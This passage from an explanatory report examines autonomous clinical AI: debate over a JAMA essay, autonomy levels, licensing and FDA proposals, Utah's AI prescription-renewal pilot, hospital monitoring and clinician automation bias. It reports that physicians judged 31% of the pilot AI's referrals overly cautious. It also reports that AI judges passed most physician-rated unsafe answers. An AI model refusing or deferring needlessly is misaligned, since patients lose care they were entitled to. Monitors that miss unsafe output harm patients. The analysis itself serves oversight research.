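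The AMA's John Whyte objects that many of the studies behind the essay are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that not all of them support its conclusion. TecnoAndroid reports that Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and the forecast concerns the next four. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether AI will improve, but it does not address Whyte's objection, because a much better model that researchers test only on actors will still be untested on patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol makes the same criticism in a comment that Southwick quotes, calling the claim that AI may outperform doctors in real medicine "unproven".

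Ranji notes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that over decades of quality work, hospitals have often improved the process of care without improving its outcome. They might order the recommended test more often, for example, without more patients recovering, because the two were only weakly linked. Most comparisons of AI with physicians measure processes. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, where an LLM improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

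Emanuel and his co-authors could point out that the Kenyan system only advised clinicians, who made the decisions, so the trial tested the kind of team they expect to disappoint. It provides little evidence of what the AI would have achieved alone. But it undercuts the assumption that better plans lead to better health, and they rely on that assumption wherever they infer "the best medical care" from test scores.

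The paper acknowledges much of this. Its caveats, according to Medical Economics, include that most of the evidence comes from simulated encounters and that LLMs still behave unpredictably under some deliberately difficult tests. A few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and cases with unusual features. Many decisions are also tied to procedures that robots cannot yet perform alone, such as surgery and childbirth. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack disables the computers.

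He blames the shortage of real-world studies on the lack of rules for liability, regulation and payment. Regulators want evidence from patients before they let AI act alone, but if he is right, researchers will struggle to collect that evidence until regulators give permission. The existing studies justify controlled trials that let AI act alone on narrow tasks and measure patients' health, but they do not justify removing the clinician from ordinary care on any of the five tasks as a whole.

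### The authors' financial interests

Neal Khosla heads Curai Health, a virtual clinic that treats patients with AI and has a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, argues that Curai would benefit directly from the regulatory change the essay favours. It adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings.

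Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome a rebuttal from someone without a conflict whenever this happens. This criticises the journal more than it defends the authors. A better defence is that readers can check the argument without trusting them, because whether physicians add more mistakes than they remove when they review a good AI doesn't depend on who makes money from it.

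The financial interests matter more for the parts of the review that readers cannot easily check, such as which studies it counted and how it described them. The review cites AMIE as evidence that AI is better at gathering information, but Tu and colleagues concluded that the physicians were about as good. This may be an honest difference in interpretation, but it is still a good reason for someone with no financial interest in AI to repeat the review.

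## The case for autonomy by degrees, with limits and monitoring

Supporters of autonomy by degrees think the amount of human control should depend on the task and on how much harm a mistake would do. Renewing a blood pressure tablet that a patient has taken for years carries less risk than starting a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Supporters might let AI renew the tablet without anyone approving the case, provided the AI stays within set limits and people monitor its results. They would probably want a doctor to decide on the stroke drug.

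Supporters of gradual autonomy accept that a doctor's review can add more mistakes than it removes once an AI system is accurate enough. But good test scores do not guarantee healthier patients, so they want to give AI authority one task at a time, based on how well it performs in practice.

The AMA moved towards this view in October 2026, four months after its delegates asked for laws to keep AI tools under the treating physician's direction. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA now holds that AI's clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA's framework is not binding. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as AI gains autonomy.

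### Five levels of authority

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for the authority that clinical software holds. Applied to insulin for type 2 diabetes, its five levels could look like this:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software charts the patient's blood sugar |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests a higher dose, and the clinician writes the order |
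| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the order, which goes nowhere until the clinician approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It changes the dose itself, within a range that a clinician has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's diabetes for months and revises the plan as needed |

A level applies to one task in one setting. The same software could adjust insulin by itself (A3) but only suggest adding a second drug (A1).

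One of the scale's two main boundaries is between A1 and A2, where the AI starts preparing orders that are ready to carry out. At A1, a clinician who agrees with the advice still has to write the order, and may notice a problem while doing so. At A2, the clinician can send it with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require the clinician to give explicit, informed approval of the particular case before the order goes out.

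The other boundary lies between A2 and A3, where the AI begins to act without anyone approving each case. Safety then depends on what the AI is allowed to do and how quickly someone notices a mistake. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that failures in systems that act happen faster and are harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight matters most before a serious or irreversible action and least as a nominal review at the end.

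Liu and Liu want two kinds of record to accompany this authority. An "automation scope of practice" lists what the AI may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" sets out the evidence that justifies this authority and the risks that remain. If the conditions are no longer met, the hospital should withhold the action, move the AI to a lower level of autonomy or suspend it. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes triggers for closer review of a task, including irreversible harm, urgency and conflicting information.

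The scale helps people state how much authority an AI system has, but it does not measure whether the system is safe at that level. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice for a task. They also call for independent tests of whether people classify the same system consistently.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

Emanuel and Wachter disagree about whether AI alone will give better care than physicians who use it, but they agree on how to allow AI to practice autonomously. In a JAMA article published in late April 2026, they and Alon Bergman, a fellow of a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that the United States license autonomous AI much as it licenses doctors. Bressman, Shachar and Stern had already raised the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025).

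Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, the institute where he is a fellow, using the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would first have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work at the centre under supervision, as new doctors do in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases.

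If the AI system did well enough over a set number of patients, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand serious cases, and anything outside its licence, to a human. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

The authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify these systems. States would have to accept its certification but could still make rules about supervision and which tasks AI may do. The authors call the existing federal framework for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", in a passage quoted in Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026).

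The exam is the weakest part of the proposal. Exams work for doctors partly because someone who passes usually has ordinary abilities that the exam does not test, such as noticing that a patient looks confused. An AI system could score far above the median and still lack some of these abilities. The supervised period is a better test because it involves the patients the AI will treat. But it needs clinicians to review the cases, and the health centre in Bergman's example has few or none.

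Bergman wants autonomous AI mainly because there is a shortage of doctors. AI that assists clinicians can save them time, but the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see. In his view, only AI that handles some care with little or no supervision adds capacity.

### What the FDA is considering

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has begun to consider a similar approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the FDA says on its page for the paper that it is not proposing any change of policy. The paper is separate from the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support and, unlike the EU AI Act, imposes no duties.

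The FDA suggests judging the risk of an AI function by how independently it acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing an action, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

The FDA's examples show why it needs both axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Liu and Liu's scale would put both at A3 if the AI acted within fixed limits, so a regulator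 that used only that scale would miss an important difference between them.

The FDA does not consider an answer less directive because it adds "talk to your doctor." Advice to patients may also rank higher than the same advice to clinicians, because patients cannot easily check it.

Before release, the FDA would assess a device's competence in two stages. In the first, benchmarking, testers would run the finished product through many cases without treating patients. They might check whether it recognises an emergency, signals uncertainty, calculates a dose from kidney function and understands different dialects. A device that sent everyone to the emergency department would also fail.

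In the second stage, clinical confirmation, testers could use past patients' data, run the device silently beside ordinary care, have it talk to trained actors, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two possible standards for comparison: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters because a device could beat the median clinician and still make mistakes that a panel would catch.

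After release, manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. The FDA asks whether this monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, strongly favours this trade-off. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a company. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant in practice to accept the same trade-off for other devices.

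Monitoring protects later patients, but not the ones whose injuries reveal the fault. This trade-off is easier to defend for strep throat than for stroke.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of its grid would require. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

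### Systems that already work within limits

The autonomous system that screens for diabetic retinopathy has simple limits, since it looks only for that disease, only in people with diabetes, and doesn't treat anyone. If it raises a false alarm, an eye specialist examines the patient and can correct the mistake. A missed case is more serious, because the patient's eyes might go unexamined until the next screening.

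Insulin dosing gives quicker feedback, and the voice assistant in the 2023 trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite adjusted only insulin. The FDA cleared a related product, UpDoc, in December 2025. As Innolitics describes it, an LLM talks to the patient, fixed rules ("a deterministic protocol on the inside") govern the treatment, and a clinician supervises. The LLM could still misunderstand what a patient says, but it should not be able to invent a dosing rule.

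Utah is testing a broader kind of autonomy. Its pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, began around the start of 2026, and the state planned from the outset to phase out physicians' approval. A patient confirms they are in Utah, and the AI reviews their prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine is still working. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

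The pilot covers about 190 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) mentions treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the list excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out further limits. The AI may not renew prescriptions for controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It must pass a case to a physician if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

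The pilot has three phases:

1. A physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale.
2. The AI issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards, which moves the AI to A3.
3. Clinicians check only a random sample of the AI's decisions.

Accounts differ on how many decisions will be reviewed in the second phase. Healthesystems says the phase covers 1,000 patients, up from 250 in the first, and that clinicians will review every decision after it is made. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will review a sample of only 10% of cases.

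Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months, when physicians still approved every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

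These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate the AI's performance. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, the sample was small, and approval by either physician counted as agreement. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a new symptom, they could have approved the resulting mistake.

Utah has started an independent review. In May, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing medical records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

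About three months into the pilot, the same office published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

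In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the patient (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The ACP added that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first phase, which was still under way in August, but not of the later ones.

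### How a hospital monitors AI after launch

A hospital that lets software adjust insulin on its wards would log the software's version and input data, the dose it set, any change staff made and the patient's blood sugar afterwards. Without the version number, staff could not tell whether a run of low readings began with an update.

Someone then has to review a sample of cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two samples separate. A random sample, including cases that raised no alarm, shows how often the AI is wrong. A second sample concentrates on high-risk cases, such as patients with failing kidneys. Mixing the two could make mistakes look more common than they are.

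Clinicians cannot review everything AI produces. One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Some teams therefore use a second AI model, called an AI judge, to grade the first model's output. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A high rate of agreement between judge and clinicians can hide this problem. If clinicians rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe, a judge that passes all 100 still agrees with them 95% of the time.

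The hospital should decide in advance what would make it suspend the software. The trigger might be a single case of dangerously low blood sugar caused by the software, or staff correcting more than a set share of doses in a week. After a vendor's update, the hospital might return the software to A2, with a clinician approving each dose until someone has tested the new version. Abou Mrad and colleagues want teams to reverse a change that harms clinical performance, even if the AI judge's scores have improved.

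Bergman advises hospitals to set up this kind of oversight now instead of waiting for Congress. He also wants them to test each system on their own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over, and he gives Epic's sepsis model as an example.

Hospitals may not be doing much of this monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor's blog post, describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The post's title overstates the finding, because a hospital may monitor a system without reporting it in a published study.

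LLMs are harder to monitor because a hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which tracks abilities that many tasks require, such as summarising or reasoning, instead of monitoring each task separately. If a model began to leave facts out of discharge summaries, for example, the hospital would know to check its referral letters too. This approach could still miss a fault that affected only one task.

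### Expanding limits and late discoveries

Limits on AI may gradually loosen. Doctronic left injectables off its drug list for safety, but co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add more drugs once the system has proved safe. The other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah also had AI pilots involving Legion, Nolla and August.

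This approach is meant to give AI more authority as evidence accumulates, so expansion is not in itself a failure. The danger is that the pressure mostly favors expansion, because a company can earn money from each drug it adds to the list, while few people gain from removing one.

An expiry date helps because the developer has to make its case again or lose its authority. Utah's agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can cancel it sooner. Publishing the results that an AI system must achieve before it advances to the next phase would also help. The state's letter to the medical board requires "consistent safety" in the first phase but gives no figure.

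Monitoring also finds harm only after it has happened, and rare harm takes longest to find. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously harmed a patient, the chance of seeing no such case in the first 250 renewals would be about 78%. If clinicians later checked a random 10% of renewals, they would review, on average, one in ten of the harmful ones.

AI should be allowed autonomy only where people can tolerate finding a mistake late. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) make a similar argument about AI that takes physical action, such as a machine that repositions patients. They think it should have the authority to act only if it is competent and people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat the damage, and limit the consequences.

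The same test is useful for software that never touches a patient. An insulin dose that is slightly too low would usually pass, because the next blood sugar readings reveal the error and a higher dose corrects it. Clot-dissolving treatment would fail, because it can cause irreversible bleeding in the brain.

Prescription renewals are harder to judge. Each one lasts 90 days at most, and patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, in person or remotely. But the medical board warns that people who keep refilling a drug without an assessment can spend months or years on outdated or inferior treatment. Counting serious incidents would not reveal this, so Utah would need to track measures such as blood pressure over time. It would also need to compare patients who use the AI with patients who see a doctor and with patients who run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment.

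## Whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice

A clinician who decides every case can protect patients from an AI's mistakes only by noticing them, and in experiments clinicians often missed them. When researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of them. These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians at every level of experience. But the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's health depended on the answer, so the results do not show how many errors clinicians catch in ordinary practice.

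### Why checking fails

Checking AI advice takes attention, which is limited. Sánchez notes that working memory holds about four pieces of information, which restricts how many diagnoses a doctor can weigh under time pressure, and that fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads reduce vigilance. A tired doctor given an AI's list of five possible diagnoses may struggle to think of one that isn't on it.

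A long record of correct advice also discourages checking. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 images a day with software that is wrong 1% of the time. She will get a wrong output about once every two days, and her other checks will confirm that the software was right. She might naturally check less carefully after a few months.

Fluent wording may make this worse, because an LLM can state a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, while an unsure colleague might hesitate. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence about the timing of AI advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came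 first. Otherwise, physicians tended to use the explanation to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt it.

A clinician in a hurry has an obvious reason to accept a plausible answer. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2011 review listed lack of time as one influence on automation bias. *Trust or Verify?*, a trial protocol, warns that "mounting cognitive demands" may gradually affect the quality of diagnosis in real clinics. The trial gave every physician the same 75 minutes to diagnose six patients, so it cannot show how much difference hurrying makes.

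Disagreeing with the software is also harder than agreeing with it. A doctor can accept a recommendation with one click, but to reject it she has to work out her own answer and perhaps defend it. Sánchez points out that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a right one. But if she follows the software and the patient does badly, she can at least point to what it recommended.

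### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. They had to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which low numbers mean a finding is benign and high numbers mean it may be cancer.

The system was a simulation, so the researchers could control when it was wrong. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

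| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives each group's correction rate. Of the 12 wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists corrected two or three on average, and very experienced ones five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

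The third column shows that the radiologists gave a wrong category to nearly a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. Across the 28 right suggestions in the test set, an inexperienced radiologist made about six such mistakes and a very experienced one about five. The inexperienced group therefore introduced more errors than it removed, while the very experienced group introduced about as many as it removed. Some of these mistakes may have been reasonable differences of opinion about neighbouring categories.

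*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, reports that the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience. It also reports that the radiologists read faster as the experiment went on. They may have come to trust the system or just got used to the screen.

The experiment compared mammograms with right AI suggestions to those with wrong ones. It did not compare reading with and without AI, so it cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right on their own.

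A later, smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), made that comparison by having nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

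The new result supports the earlier finding that inexperienced readers are the most easily misled, but differs on how well experience protects readers. This may be because a mark on a blood vessel shows the reader exactly where to look, while a suggested category for a whole mammogram does not. With so few readers, the difference could also be due to chance.

AI can also mislead by leaving something unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. The researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors, but the drop is still worrying because an unmarked image gives the reader no particular advice to check.

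*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review written for sonographers, cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment with sonographers during live scanning.

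### Biased advice with explanations

American regulators have asked developers to make the logic of their models open to review, in the hope that clinicians will notice bad advice if they can see the basis for it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in a vignette study, in which participants judge written cases instead of treating patients.

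The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 American states. Each read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and saw their test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

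The clinicians first judged two cases without AI. Then they judged six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

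Clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or removed.

| AI advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The loss from biased advice was therefore about four times as large as the gain from standard advice when there was no heatmap. Whether such an AI would do more harm than good overall depends on how often it is wrong. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

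The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with heatmaps reversing more than half of the loss or making it worse.

The researchers had expected a clearer benefit because they made the biased models' heatmaps obviously wrong. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps showed the model focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as an example. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted still had to work out that the model was guessing from the patient's age. Jabbour says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

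The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and answered a web survey away from their patients. They were also generalists, and radiologists might have learned more from the heatmaps. But generalists often receive this kind of advice and decide on treatment.

### Doctors trained to use language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (preprint 2025, journal publication 2026), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had learned about LLMs would catch an LLM's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically.

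Each physician had to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to look at the AI's advice.

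Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received flawed advice. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also made physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group).

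These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, then on the three cases with flawed advice, the group that received it scored about 28 points lower than the other group.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but this hardly affects the result, because the researchers planted the errors. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the problem, but as Sánchez points out, the trial does not show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison. The same team has since tested whether nudges can make physicians more careful (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

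Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that the trial may show the ordinary effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A misleading referral letter might have done as much harm. Both groups of physicians got advice from ChatGPT, and the advice differed only in whether it was right. The trial therefore cannot show that physicians gave the advice extra weight because it came from a machine.

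Adding a third group would separate the two explanations. Its members would read the same flawed recommendations but believe that a human colleague had written them. If they did as badly as the group that knew the advice came from ChatGPT, wrong information would be enough to explain the result. If they did better, the difference would be the effect of knowing the advice came from AI.

A fourth group with no advice would show how much of the 14-point difference was harm from the flawed advice. Some of the difference may be help that the flawed group missed, because the other group had correct recommendations in all six cases. Jabbour and colleagues could separate the two effects because they also measured accuracy without AI. In their study, clinicians who saw no heatmaps did about 14 points worse with biased advice than with standard advice, and 11 points worse than with no AI. *Effects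 of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an earlier trial with a full control group. Eleven physicians assessed 16 cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and another eleven assessed them without it. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in half of the cases.

The available evidence supports the objection. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

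If doctors follow confident advice from anyone, a hospital that relies on them to catch the AI's errors still has a problem, because patients still get the wrong diagnosis. A course on the weaknesses of AI may miss much of that problem, and asking a human specialist instead would not remove it. However, a fault in widely used software could mislead doctors in hundreds of hospitals, while a specialist who misunderstands a disease misleads only the doctors who consult her.

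### Whether clinicians keep the skill to check

The participants in these experiments had learned to diagnose mostly without AI, and future reviewers may be worse prepared. Natali (2025) distinguishes deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", in which AI deprives people, especially trainees, of the chance to develop new abilities.

The main direct evidence of deskilling is the 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish endoscopy centres had introduced software that points out possible polyps during the examination. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and after its introduction.

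Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change and in 145 of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop was still associated with exposure to AI after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Because the study was observational, Sánchez lists trends over time, seasonal differences and differences between patients as other possible explanations for the drop. Even after adjustment, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasts.

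Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skills but grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen, so they searched less actively when the software was off. This would hurt patients just as much in the short term, but doctors might recover quickly once they noticed the habit. Researchers could learn more by following similar centres without the software over the same months, and by testing the doctors again after they had worked without it for a while.

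The software probably helped patients while it was on. In a separate trial with 685 patients, which Sánchez also describes, similar software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of unaided skill would matter when the software was unavailable or missed something.

Sánchez searched four databases, most recently on 20 August 2026, and found no other study that directly measured deskilling. He selected the studies alone, so he may have missed some. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, the Association of American Medical Colleges says more broadly that research suggests overusing AI can hurt critical thinking, clinical skills and creativity. The colonoscopy study covers only one visual task, so it cannot support such a general claim.

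By autumn 2026, some hospitals were acting without waiting for stronger evidence. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reported that the American hospital system Banner Health was scrutinising every AI tool before its trainees could use it. Banner's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

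Scrutinising an AI tool in advance cannot show how using it affects clinicians. To find that out, a hospital would have to test them without AI from time to time, and it makes sense to start with trainees. The doctors in the colonoscopy study were experienced and had already developed skills they could lose, whereas a trainee who always works with the software may never find out what she would have missed without it. Sánchez suggests such audits as a possible safety measure, though he says researchers still need to establish that they work.

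Hospital leaders disagree about how much the loss of old skills matters. In a Newsweek conference discussion reported in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, November 2026), Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable and that health systems need to decide which skills to retain.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, was more optimistic. He once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, better technology lets them handle many of those complications without open surgery.

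Chehade's example shows that a profession can safely lose a skill once something else replaces it. But as long as hospitals rely on doctors to catch AI errors, doctors need to be able to make the diagnosis themselves, or at least recognise a wrong one. If AI became so reliable that this skill no longer mattered, there would be little reason to require a doctor's review.

### The missing correction rates

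None of these studies measured how many wrong AI outputs clinicians correct in routine care. The experimental figures could be too low, because doctors may take more care when a real patient is at risk. They could also be too high, because people may be worse at spotting errors that occur only once in a hundred cases. Wrong advice made up 30% of the test set in the mammogram experiment and half of the AI advice in Jabbour's.

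A hospital can easily count how often its clinicians override the AI, but this count does not show what share of the AI's errors they correct. A wrong output that a clinician accepted looks the same in the records as a right one. To measure that share, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of cases, including those where the clinician and the AI agreed, and compare both answers with what was actually wrong with the patient.

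Measuring how often clinicians correct wrong AI advice takes a lot of work when errors are rare. A hospital would need roughly 100 wrong outputs to estimate the correction rate to within about 10 percentage points. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers would have to go through about 10,000 cases to find that many.

Studies should record whether a clinician's wrong answers match the AI's, because a doctor can get a case wrong without relying on the software. Two simulations from 2026 did this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted automation bias only when a trainee's answer about a breast image matched the AI's wrong suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* looked for physicians' diagnoses that matched wrong suggestions they could see.

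Checking is easier in breast screening, though less complete, because some missed cancers come to light before the next screening. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. Radiologists who used AI in a real screening programme therefore do not seem to have missed more cancers overall, but the trial does not show how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

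## Whether a clinician with AI does better than either alone

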